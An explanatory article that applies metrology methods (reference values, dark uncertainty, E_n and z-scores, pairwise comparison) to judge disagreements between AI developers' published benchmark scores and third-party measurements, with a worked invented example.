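# Detecting systematic bias between developer and third-party measurements of AI capability

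## What it means for two measurements of a model to disagree

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An evaluator runs an AI model on the tasks, marks each output and reports a score, usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects, and a model solves one by changing the project's code so that a set of tests passes. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Outside organisations often run the same benchmarks on the same model, and their scores often differ from the developer's.

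Two measurements of the same model can differ by a fraction of a point or by tens of points. On the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% with one piece of software around the model and 62.7% with another. Such a gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone measured badly. To judge it, readers need to know what each party was trying to measure and how much of the difference would recur if both measured again.

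### How a score comes about

A model's published percentage score depends on a series of choices about how to test it, as well as on the model itself. Epoch AI describes most of these choices in *Why benchmarking is hard*, based on its own experience of running benchmarks.

The evaluator first picks a model version, as one product name can cover several. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The evaluator then chooses the prompt, the text that gives the model its task. Epoch AI found that four public code libraries used four different instructions for the same GPQA questions, with default temperatures (the randomness in the model's choice of words) from 0 to 1. Prompt and temperature matter little for recent models on a simple question-and-answer test. When Epoch AI varied both for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average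 scores ran from 74% to 80%, but scores from a single implementation also varied within that range.

The scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model prompts, tools and memory and runs it through a task, matters much more. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The evaluator also decides how much compute to allow, including how many attempts the model gets and how many tokens (word fragments) it may use. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, set a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified.

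Tasks that involve running code need an execution environment, such as a virtual machine, which can fail. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. Outside evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an internet connection to computers run by the developer or another company. A cut-off reply or a refused request can then be scored as a wrong answer.

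Scoring, the last step, uses rules and programs to turn an output into a mark. For GPQA, a program usually searches the reply for the chosen letter. Epoch AI gives no credit when the letter is not in the required format, so Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% on questions where random guessing would average 25%.

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, through compute, attempts, prompting, tuning and choice of version. An evaluator who gets less than the model's best has under-elicited it.

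### Who measures

Developers measure a model first, before release and with full access to it. Among the independent organisations, Epoch AI runs a set of benchmarks with the same documented settings for every model and lets readers inspect the logs of most runs. Artificial Analysis tests models through their APIs in a standardised environment. *How We Built This*, the methodology page of a 2026 project that compares developers' scores with outside ones, counts 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis. ARC Prize maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks and tests new models on them. Vals AI publishes its own benchmark runs. According to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026), Vals AI's score of 95.00% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified matched the 95.0% on a public leaderboard. METR and Apollo Research work mainly on safety evaluations, some of them in partnership with developers.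 Independent measurements have had limited effect on public opinion of models. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that the numbers from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are not the ones people cite most.

Governments also evaluate models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, by the time of Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. It has since changed its name, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. In summer 2026 it worked with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Both belong to an international network of such institutes from nine countries and the European Union (UK AISI, 2026).

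### The measurand, and two kinds of error

The international committee JCGM maintains the standard vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. Its entry *2.3 measurand* defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured" and gives a steel rod as one example. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, even a perfect reading gives the wrong number, and the person measuring has to correct it.

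For an AI model, the measurand is the performance of a stated version, under stated conditions, on a stated set of tasks. It is hard to decide how much to state. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) treats benchmarks as measuring instruments and holds that any change to the measurement procedure creates a new instrument. Taken strictly, this would mean that evaluators with different prompts are using different instruments, and hardly any published scores would be comparable. If the measurand is just "GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond", every difference in setup becomes a possible source of error. A sensible description probably fixes what a user of the score would care about (version, reasoning effort, tools, number of attempts) and leaves out the wording of the prompt. ARC Prize treats its two harnesses as measuring different things, one the performance of models on a common minimal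 interface and the other the performance of a model with the memory features its developer built for it. On that reading, its two scores do not contradict each other.

The set of tasks needs stating as well. According to a summary by Future Ethics, a report by the US standards institute NIST criticises evaluations that confuse accuracy on a benchmark's particular questions with accuracy on questions of that kind in general. The size of the error depends on which accuracy is being estimated. For a model that gets 55% of GPQA Diamond right, the selection of the benchmark's 198 questions can add a standard error of up to √(0.55 × 0.45 / 198), or about 3.5 percentage points, to an estimate of general accuracy. Running the same questions again does not reduce this error. But a developer and an outsider who use the same questions share it, so it does little to explain why their results differ.

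JCGM defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Bias is an estimate of systematic error. Estimating systematic error requires a reference value, which is an agreed value to compare the measurement with.

Repeatability is how closely results agree under JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, in which the same people repeat a measurement with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the places, people and measuring systems differ, and the procedures may differ too. Epoch AI's 16 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, with a mean of 55 ± 3%, tested repeatability. The gap between that mean and the 65% Anthropic had claimed for the same model is a failure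 of reproducibility. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not determine which ones, because those who run benchmarks often do not report their prompt and temperature.

### What two scores can show

A simple model makes the limits of such a comparison plain. It follows the pattern of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, the standard for comparing laboratories, whose basic model has a general mean, a laboratory component of bias and an error term. Let c be the model's capability under the stated conditions, b an evaluator's bias and e the sampling error of that evaluator's runs:

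developer's score = c + b₁ + e₁

outside score = c + b₂ + e₂

The offset is the developer's score minus the outside score for the same model on the same benchmark, in percentage points. It is positive when the developer reports more. *How We Built This* uses the same sign: the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%, and the offset is +0.2. In the terms of the model,

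offset = (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The capability c has dropped out. More runs will shrink e₁ and e₂, but no number of runs will split b₁ − b₂ into its two parts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the offset was +10, and, leaving sampling error aside, all of these are compatible with it:

| If the reference value were | Developer's bias | Outside evaluator's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | +10 | 0 |
| 60% | +5 | −5 |
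| 65% | 0 | −10 |
| 70% | −5 | −15 |

In the last row, both parties underestimate the model's capability. The developer's number looks inflated next to the third party's, but it is the more accurate of the two. Two measurements can also agree closely and both be wrong, since b₁ and b₂ may be equal and large.

If the two parties measured different quantities, the offset also includes c₁ − c₂, the true difference between those quantities. A single offset, even a well-measured one, does not show that the developer's next model will have a similar offset. Showing that requires many pairs of measurements.

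### Why the offset can go either way

People usually suspect the developer, whose motive is easy to see. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) notes that people use launch scores to decide which laboratory is ahead and often which model to use. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) says that the primary incentive of industrial actors is to demonstrate the superiority of their latest product. A developer can raise its reported score without falsifying anything, for example by reporting the best of several scaffolds or a majority vote over many answers. It can also test a different model from the one it releases. Meta admitted in spring 2025 that it had promoted scores from a version other than the one it made available to developers, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

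Choosing which benchmarks to publish can also make a model look more capable, but it creates no offset, because each score may be correct. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old American models. On CAISI's own suite, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond before starting its evaluation.

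A positive offset can also arise because the developer knows better how to run its model. OpenAI made this case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but it uses these settings in its own products, so they are hard to dismiss as tricks for the test. Whether 13.3% was an under-elicited score still depends on the measurand, since it was a fair measurement of performance on a minimal interface common to all models.

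Outside evaluators can get low scores because they test many models with a single standard setup. This is cheaper and makes the models comparable with one another, but the setup suits some models badly. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. The choice of API can also lower scores. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own API and the common standard one.

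Outside evaluators also have interests. Epoch AI drew criticism in a dispute over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath because it disclosed OpenAI's funding only after OpenAI announced o3. An evaluator that needs a developer's money or early access to its models has some reason to be lenient. A government institute that compares its own country's models with a rival's may be harsher on the rival's. CAISI committed to its benchmark suite in advance, which guards against picking benchmarks by their results but not against bias in how it runs them.

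For dangerous capabilities, the developer's incentive can reverse. A high score on a test of help with biological weapons, for example, may oblige a company to add safeguards or delay a release, so the company loses nothing by half-hearted elicitation and may avoid these burdens. The offset would then tend to be negative, though this prediction is based on incentives rather than measured offsets. Developers can also have an interest in high scores on such tests. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench among the model's achievements. Differences in access further complicate the comparison, because developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, while an evaluator who has only the public version may end up measuring its refusals.

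In published comparisons, developers' scores are sometimes higher than third-party scores and sometimes lower. Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight models, one per developer. Six reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by up to 2.8 points (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick), and two were lower, by up to 2.7 points (Mistral Large, whose "reported" score came from a third party that Mistral endorsed). None of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare, but eight models and one benchmark are limited evidence for such a general claim. Epoch AI also used its own scores as the reference, and acknowledged that the comparison would not detect a bias in its own method.

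### Faults that both scores can share

AgroParisTech's *Bias*, a teaching page from a French university, divides total bias into a part due to the measurement method and a part due to the laboratory. Everyone who uses the method shares the first part, so it cancels out of the offset, as c does.

Training on the test questions raises a model's score whoever runs the test, so the developer's and the third party's results rise together. *How We Built This* lists such training among the things its comparison cannot detect. Testing on questions the model cannot have seen is a better check. CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 91% on GPQA Diamond, which is public, but at 44% and 60% on PortBench, its own unpublished software benchmark. Training on the GPQA Diamond questions would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness at long programming tasks, and CAISI does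 not say that DeepSeek trained on the questions.

NIST distinguishes this from a model finding solutions during the test, for instance on a website that hosts the benchmark. The latter can create an offset, since one evaluator may allow internet access and the other may not.

A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. Saxon and colleagues observe that a scholar and an answer key both get 100% on an exam, though the answer key has none of the scholar's intelligence. In such a case the exam lacks construct validity, which is evidence that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The problem is common. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a study of 445 benchmark papers that found flaws in definitions, task selection or statistical analysis in nearly all of the benchmarks. A developer and an outside evaluator can agree exactly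 on a benchmark score even if the benchmark has these flaws.

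## Choosing a reference value when no true score is known

Estimating a bias requires a reference value, and nobody knows a model's true score. National measurement laboratories often face the same problem. If two of them disagree about the amount of lead in a piece of solder, there may be no more accurate laboratory to determine which is right. So several laboratories measure the same material, compute a reference value from their results, and publish how far each result lies from it.

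AI evaluators could do the same when several of them have scored the same model. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide whose scores should count and how much disagreement between evaluators to treat as normal. Changing those decisions can turn a developer's failure into a pass even if the scores stay the same.

### Key comparisons

Metrologists call such an exercise a key comparison. Its results help countries accept each other's calibration certificates. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) sets out the rules in *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021). Either one object travels from laboratory to laboratory, or each laboratory gets its own sample. Every laboratory reports a value and a standard uncertainty, which corresponds to the standard error of a benchmark score. The organisers then combine the values into a key comparison reference value.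 This is usually a consensus value, meaning one derived from the laboratories' own results.

A laboratory's degree of equivalence is its deviation from the reference value, together with the expanded uncertainty of that deviation. For laboratory i with result xᵢ and a reference value R,

Dᵢ = xᵢ − R

U(Dᵢ) = 2 × u(Dᵢ)

where u(Dᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of the deviation. Doubling it gives a range that should cover the true deviation about 95% of the time. A deviation of 3 ± 4 is consistent with the reference, and a deviation of 3 ± 2 is not.

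Metrologists disagree about what the reference value means. BIPM considers it a close approximation of the true value. The Consultative Committee for Thermometry, which oversees comparisons of temperature standards, reviewed its past comparisons in a guide, CCT (2026), and found that participants had nearly always declined to make that claim. One report said the reference value had "no physical meaning" and was only a common baseline. The guide now defines the reference value as the best estimate of the true value that the comparison's measurements allow.

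In AI evaluation, a consensus of third-party scores can always serve as a baseline, but it estimates the model's capability only if the evaluators' errors centre on zero. Under-elicitation is a reason to doubt that they do, because it can only lower scores.

Some comparisons avoid the problem because their reference does not depend on the participants. The *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) mentions one on gas mixtures, where the organising laboratory prepared the mixtures by weighing the ingredients and so knew their composition in advance. Nobody can build a language model with a known capability in this way. A dummy program that returns a known set of right and wrong answers would test an evaluator's scoring, but not its elicitation.

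### Three ways to compute the reference

The simplest method that takes account of the uncertainties is the inverse-variance mean. Each result gets a weight of one over its squared standard uncertainty:

wᵢ = 1/uᵢ²

R = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

u(R) = 1/√Σwᵢ

The inverse-variance weighted mean has the smallest mean squared error if all the laboratories measure the same quantity without bias, their errors are independent and Gaussian, and their stated uncertainties are reliable. It works badly when a laboratory states a very small uncertainty and is wrong. An AI evaluator can get a small standard error by running a benchmark many times, but this doesn't reduce its bias. With a standard error of 0.5 points, it would get sixteen times the weight of an evaluator with a standard error of 2 points.

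The median does not use the stated uncertainties, and extreme results have little effect on it. In a comparison of zinc in bovine liver, the organisers set aside six of 25 results before taking the median. Possolo, Koepke and colleagues point out in *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons* that the median was 456.2 mg/kg with or without those six. According to CCT, the median is optimal when all the results are equally uncertain and their errors follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian does.

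The uncertainty of a median is awkward to calculate. A common formula is 1.25 × s/√n, where n is the number of results and s is 1.48 times the median distance of the results from their median. The formula holds for large samples from a Gaussian distribution, but CCT remarks that there would be no reason to use the median with such a sample.

Both methods assume that the stated uncertainties, or a common uncertainty used in their place, explain why the results differ, but often they don't. Physicists have measured the gravitational constant hundreds of times since 1798, and their results still scatter far more than their stated uncertainties can explain. Koepke and colleagues report that one group moved its apparatus from France to the United States to look for the cause. Metrologists call this excess scatter dark uncertainty, and they can estimate its size without knowing its cause.

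The third method, a random-effects mean, makes room for it. The model has the same form as the one for two scores in the previous section:

xᵢ = c + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here c is the true value, and the random error eᵢ has standard deviation uᵢ. The model treats the biases bᵢ as draws from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ (tau), the dark uncertainty. CCT stresses that "random" here means only that the biases are unknown, so a laboratory's bias may be constant.

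The usual way to estimate τ comes from the medical statisticians DerSimonian and Laird. It starts with Cochran's Q, which measures the scatter of the results around the inverse-variance mean R:

Q = Σ(xᵢ − R)²/uᵢ²

If the stated uncertainties explain all the scatter, Q should be about n − 1. The excess gives the dark uncertainty:

τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σuᵢ⁻² − Σuᵢ⁻⁴/Σuᵢ⁻²)

or zero if the result is negative. The new weights are wᵢ = 1/(uᵢ² + τ²), and the formulas for R and u(R) stay as before. When τ is zero, the method reduces to the inverse-variance mean. As τ grows, the weights become more equal, so a laboratory can no longer dominate by stating a tiny uncertainty.

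Ignoring dark uncertainty can make a combined result look much more certain than it is. In *Titanic overconfidence*, Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three measurements of features about 13 nanometres wide on a silicon chip. Each measurement used a different method, and the results were 12.9 ± 0.3, 13.4 ± 0.2 and 12.6 ± 0.3 nm. A random-effects model combined them into 13.0 ± 0.8 nm, which is less certain than any of the three alone. Models that assumed the results were consistent understated the uncertainty by up to a factor of five.

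When evaluators run the same benchmark questions, the standard error used to compare their scores should cover only what varies when another party runs those questions. The evaluators share the error that comes from selecting the questions. If their stated standard errors include this shared error, Q comes out too small and real disagreement appears to fall within the stated uncertainties.

Scores also have a ceiling at 100%. The models above assume that a three-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful near the top. Koepke and colleagues suggest converting such proportions to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before the analysis. On that scale, the step from 95% to 98% is about eight times as large as the step from 50% to 53%.

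### The tests in NIST's Decision Tree

NIST offers two free web tools for this work. The Consensus Builder computes reference values and degrees of equivalence. The Decision Tree helps users choose the method, using up to three statistical tests. Cochran's Q tests whether the results are mutually consistent, the Shapiro-Wilk test checks whether they look Gaussian, and a third test checks whether they lie symmetrically around their median.

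| Consistent? | Symmetric? | Gaussian? | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | not tested | Yes | DerSimonian-Laird mean |
| Yes | not tested | No | Weighted median |
| No | Yes | Yes | Random effects, Gaussian biases |
| No | Yes | No | Random effects, Laplace biases |
| No | No | not tested | Random effects, skewed biases |

The tree recommends the DerSimonian-Laird mean even for results that pass the consistency test, in case the test has missed some dark uncertainty. The three methods for inconsistent results are Bayesian versions of the random-effects model.

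CCT repeats NIST's advice to reject consistency at a p-value of 10% or less, a Gaussian shape below 5%, and symmetry only below 1%. The thresholds differ because some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, missing real dark uncertainty does more harm than allowing for some that isn't there.

The tests are weak when there are few participants. Possolo and colleagues consider fewer than ten results a small number for Cochran's test and suggest that the whole decision tree may be unreliable with fewer than five. In a comparison of tin measurements in tomato paste, four laboratories passed the consistency test with a p-value of 0.27, but the 95% confidence interval for the dark uncertainty ran from zero to 8.8 mg/kg, eight times the typical stated uncertainty. Few AI models are likely to have ten independent scores on the same benchmark, so a passed consistency test will rarely be good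 evidence that evaluators agree.

The sources also differ on the best method for small groups. Koepke and colleagues consider the DerSimonian-Laird method most appropriate for ten or more results and recommend a Bayesian method for fewer, because DerSimonian-Laird treats its estimate of τ as exact. CCT recommends DerSimonian-Laird for mildly inconsistent results, though it concedes the method tends to be overoptimistic.

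BIPM and CCT also disagree about when to choose the method. BIPM wants the protocol to describe it before anyone measures. CCT replies that the method has to fit the data, so the organisers can fix only general principles in advance. That flexibility is risky when reputations and sales depend on the outcome. Koepke and colleagues call it "statistical malpractice" to try every method and keep the most pleasing result. They also say it may be safest always to assume some dark uncertainty, a rule evaluators could adopt before seeing any scores.

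### E_n and z-scores

A degree of equivalence has two parts, and it is convenient to reduce them to one number. The E_n score divides the deviation by its expanded uncertainty:

E_n = D / U(D)

An E_n between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Outside that range, the deviation is larger than the stated uncertainties can reasonably explain.

The z-score instead divides the deviation by a standard deviation σ that the organisers of a test choose, as a judgement of how much scatter is tolerable:

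z = (x − R) / σ

By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond ±3 is unsatisfactory, and the range between calls for a check.

E_n and z-scores can rank laboratories in opposite orders. In a key comparison of lead in solder, Canada's laboratory deviated from the reference by 5.2 ± 18.6 mg/kg and NIST by 2.2 ± 1.1 mg/kg. Canada's E_n is 0.3 and NIST's is 2.0, so NIST fails despite its smaller deviation, because it stated a much smaller uncertainty. A z-score would favour NIST whatever the choice of σ. E_n is the right test of whether a party's stated uncertainty is realistic, and z is the right test of whether its result is close enough to be useful. If a developer publishes a score without a standard error, only z can be calculated.

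### A worked example

In this invented example, four outside evaluators test a model on the same benchmark and get 71, 74, 69 and 80%, with standard errors of 2, 2, 3 and 2 points. The developer reports 82%, with a standard error of 2 points.

The outside scores have weights of 1/4, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/4, which add up to 0.861. Their inverse-variance mean is 74.2, with a standard error of 1/√0.861, or 1.1. The developer's deviation is 82 − 74.2 = 7.8. Its expanded uncertainty is 2 × √(2² + 1.1²), or 4.5, so E_n is 1.7 and the developer fails.

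But the outside evaluators do not agree among themselves. Q is 14.0, where about 3 would be normal for four scores, and chance alone would produce so large a value only about three times in a thousand. The dark uncertainty is

τ² = (14.0 − 3) / (0.861 − 0.232) = 17.5

which makes τ about 4.2 points. With the new weights the mean is 73.7 and its standard error 2.4. The developer's deviation grows slightly, to 8.3. If the developer is subject to the same dark uncertainty as everyone else, the expanded uncertainty of that deviation is 2 × √(2² + 4.2² + 2.4²), or 10.4. E_n is now 0.8, and the developer passes.

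| Reference | Value | Developer's deviation | Expanded uncertainty | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance mean | 74.2 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Median | 72.5 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Random-effects mean, no dark uncertainty for the developer | 73.7 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Random-effects mean, dark uncertainty for the developer too | 73.7 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 0.8 |

The reference value is almost the same in the first and last rows, but the verdict changes because the standard of comparison does. The first row allows the developer's result to differ from the consensus only by sampling error, while the last allows the large differences typical of outside evaluators.

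The strict test would also be unfair to the third-party evaluator that got 80%, which also has an E_n of 1.7 when measured against the inverse-variance mean of the other three. Anyone who takes the developer's 1.7 as a sign of inflated reporting should be equally suspicious of this evaluator, even though it has no stake in the model.

In the third row, the developer still fails when only the reference includes an allowance for dark uncertainty. Whether to extend the allowance to the developer depends on the purpose, as CCT says of laboratories. A laboratory can leave dark uncertainty out of a degree of equivalence meant to express what it believes about its own capability, but should include it in one meant to predict future results. For a developer, E_n = 1.3 means that its score differs from the consensus by more than its stated error can explain, while E_n = 0.8 means that it does not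 stand out from the other evaluators. Testing whether developers are a special case requires the second comparison.

Passing the test does not show that the developer is unbiased. The test uses a model in which every party has a bias, so a developer with a bias of eight points can pass if biases that large are common.

Four scores are also too few to estimate τ precisely. Possolo and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval for τ, and their method gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 18 points here. The developer passes if τ is above roughly 3 points and fails if it is below, so these scores don't determine whether the developer passes. An honest report of this comparison would give the deviation and both values of E_n and say that more evaluators are needed.

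The same reversal occurs with real measurements. In the solder comparison, the official analysis found NIST and the German laboratory BAM inconsistent with the reference value. Possolo and colleagues repeated the analysis with all ten participants' results, found a dark uncertainty of 4.3 mg/kg and concluded that the official report had unduly penalised both laboratories. They work at NIST, so they had some interest in this outcome. Much of the dark uncertainty comes from one laboratory that reported 179 mg/kg when the other nine reported between 194 and 203. For the five laboratories that counted towards the official reference, the manual by Koepke and colleagues gives a dark uncertainty of only 0.7 mg/kg. BAM then passes, but NIST, at 1.9 ± 1.8, still narrowly fails.

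### Who should count towards the reference

A single far-off result can therefore make the other laboratories' deviations look acceptable. NIST's principles forbid removing a result merely because it is far from the others, even if a statistical test marks it as an outlier. Removal requires a substantive reason, which the report has to record. In the tomato paste comparison, one laboratory reported 210 mg/kg against about 227 for the rest, and the organisers excluded it because it had departed from the protocol. In the solder comparison, only laboratories that used isotope dilution, a particularly exact chemical method, counted towards the reference value, but the organisers still published a degree of equivalence for the others.

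In the invented example, an analyst might drop the score of 80 as an outlier. The remaining three scores agree well, so the dark uncertainty falls to 0.8, and the reference value becomes 71.8. The developer's E_n then rises from 0.8, a comfortable pass, to 2.0, a clear failure. But the excluded evaluator may have been the only one to elicit the model properly.

Good reasons to exclude a score are flaws in how the evaluator obtained it, such as testing a different version of the model, counting cut-off replies as wrong answers or setting a token budget too small for the tasks. It is best to settle these criteria before looking at the developer's score, because it is hard to judge an exclusion on its merits after learning whether it would help or hurt the developer.

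If there is no good reason to exclude a result, a suitable model can limit its influence. In a comparison of microwave power sensors, the organisers removed two outliers and got a reference value of 0.9161. Possolo and colleagues kept both, used the version of the random-effects model with Laplace biases, and got 0.9156. The uncertainty of the reference value roughly doubled, mostly because their model accounted for the difficulty of estimating the dark uncertainty from a handful of results.

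The developer's own score should stay out of the reference when the aim is to test the developer for bias. If it is included, it pulls the reference towards itself. In the example, the inverse-variance mean of all five scores is 76.0 instead of 74.2, and the developer's deviation shrinks from 7.8 to 6.0. A careful analyst can undo this effect, because the developer's score and the reference are now correlated and the uncertainty of their difference is smaller:

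u²(D) = u²(developer) − u²(R)

With this formula E_n is again 1.7. But Possolo and colleagues found that official reports too often neglect the correlation, and an analyst who adds the variances as if the two values were independent would get 1.4. Including the developer also raises the estimated dark uncertainty from 4.2 to 5.0, so an extreme score widens its own tolerance. Leaving the developer out avoids both problems. Koepke and colleagues offer this leave-one-out calculation for every participant, and a test of an outside evaluator should use it too.

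If the aim is instead to estimate the model's capability, the developer's score may belong in the reference value, since the developer may have elicited the model's best performance. The developer's interest in a high score is a reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself make the score inaccurate.

### Evaluators who share software or an API

All these formulas treat the outside scores as independent. The scores are not independent if the evaluators share a harness, scoring program or API, because a fault in the shared part moves all their scores together.

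Suppose n evaluators have equal standard uncertainties u, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean is then

u² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With four evaluators and a correlation of 0.5, the mean is only as precise as the mean of 1.6 independent evaluators. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation never makes it more precise than the mean of two independent evaluators.

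A fully shared error is a bigger problem than lost precision because it does not add to the scatter, so it does not show up in Q or τ. Dixson and colleagues describe errors common to all the results as unobservable and a high priority for investigation. MiniMax says that using the standard API lowers its model's tau-bench score by 23 points. If four outside evaluators all used that API, they could agree almost perfectly. The dark uncertainty would then be near zero, and the developer would fail by a wide margin even though its own score was sound. Close agreement among outside evaluators is therefore strong evidence against a developer only if they measured the model in different ways.

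Metrology has many cases of shared error. Antibody-based vitamin D tests can read persistently high or low, depending on the antibody. Some methods of extracting arsenic from oyster tissue miss part of it, so the results err mostly on the low side, with a long lower tail. Under-elicitation resembles the oyster problem. The tree's skewed random-effects model can account for some evaluators falling short, but if they all do, no calculation from their scores alone can reveal it.

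In a key comparison, the most obvious kind of dependence arises when one laboratory has calibrated its equipment against another participant's standard. The organisers may then leave its result out of the reference value, as they did with one laboratory at the three highest temperatures of a humidity comparison. AI evaluators could apply a similar rule by averaging the scores of everyone who uses the same harness and API and counting the average as one result. To do this, they would need to publish which harness and API they used.

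### When to publish no reference value

Metrologists sometimes decide that no reference value makes sense, for example because the laboratories are in effect measuring different quantities. Koepke and colleagues say that no consensus value can be meaningful in that case. AI evaluators have the same problem whenever they differ in the tools or number of attempts they allow.

Another reason not to compute a reference value is that too much depends on the method. In a comparison of the freezing points of aluminium and silver, the participants had to vote on whether to compute one, and the majority was in favour. Canada's laboratory objected that the results showed the world's best laboratories had failed to agree, and that the list of failing laboratories changed with the method of calculation. NIST objected because the laboratories had not all measured the same object, and putting the results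 on a common basis had introduced correlations that differed from pair to pair. An earlier comparison of thermometers had ended without a reference value. Five of its 16 participants preferred to have one, but withdrew their objections so that the report could be published.

The alternative is to compare laboratories in pairs. For each pair, the report gives the difference and its expanded uncertainty:

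Dᵢⱼ = xᵢ − xⱼ

U(Dᵢⱼ) = 2 × √(uᵢ² + uⱼ² − 2 × cov(xᵢ, xⱼ))

The covariance is zero when the results are independent. The offset between a developer's score and one outside evaluator's score is a pairwise difference of this kind, and it is the only comparison available when only two scores exist.

Pairwise comparison has drawbacks. Five parties make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 95% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. CCT notes that every laboratory can be consistent with the reference value while two of them are inconsistent with each other. Pairwise differences also do not show which party is right.

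Pairwise comparisons can reveal a pattern that an average hides. In the invented example, if we take the stated standard errors at face value, the developer's 82 agrees with the outside score of 80, and the scores of 69, 71 and 74 agree with one another. Both high scores differ significantly from all three low ones, although the smallest difference, between 80 and 74, would not be significant after correcting for ten tests. The scores look more like the result of two ways of running the model than the general scatter assumed by the random-effects mean of 73.7. The useful next step is to find out what the two high scorers did alike.

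National laboratories had a similar split when 21 of them compared their standards for the triple point of water, the temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour coexist. The pooled results formed a broad group near −5 millionths of a degree and a narrower one near 110 millionths, both relative to BIPM's own standard. The organisers traced the upper group to laboratories that had been able to correct for the isotopes in their water. The official reference was the plain average of all 21 results, corrected and uncorrected, and the report acknowledged that it was not the best possible approximation of the true value.

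## Assembling pairs of scores that can be compared

Measuring an offset requires a pair of scores, but most published scores have no counterpart. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. For 98.2% of these, only one party had reported a score. Just 180 had both a developer's score and an outside one.

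Pairs are scarce, but accepting doubtful ones is risky because a wrong match can produce an offset of ten or twenty points that has nothing to do with how either party measures. Most of the work in building a set of pairs is finding out exactly what each score refers to.

### What to record for each score

Matching scores by model and benchmark name is not enough to make them comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, whose published scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, include both 63.7 and 48.8. A table of only models and scores would not show that the difference came from the harness, the software that runs the benchmark.

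Batzner and colleagues designed a standard record for benchmark results. For comparing developers with outside evaluators, a record needs at least these entries:

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test and who published the score | Launch pages and databases repeat other people's scores |
| Dates of the run, of publication and of retrieval | Models, benchmarks and web pages change |
| Exact model version | One name can cover several models |
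| Reasoning effort and token limit | More thinking often raises a score |
| Tools and scaffold | They can matter more than the prompt |
| Benchmark version and list of tasks | Evaluators leave out tasks, and authors correct them |
| Number of runs and the rule for combining them | The best of several runs is higher than their average |

The first entry prevents analysts from mistaking developers' own scores for independent ones. The Epoch AI data in one recent comparison contained 176 outside scores and 177 that developers had reported. An analyst who treated them all as independent would compare some developers' scores with themselves. Those offsets would be exactly zero, making developers look more accurate than they are.

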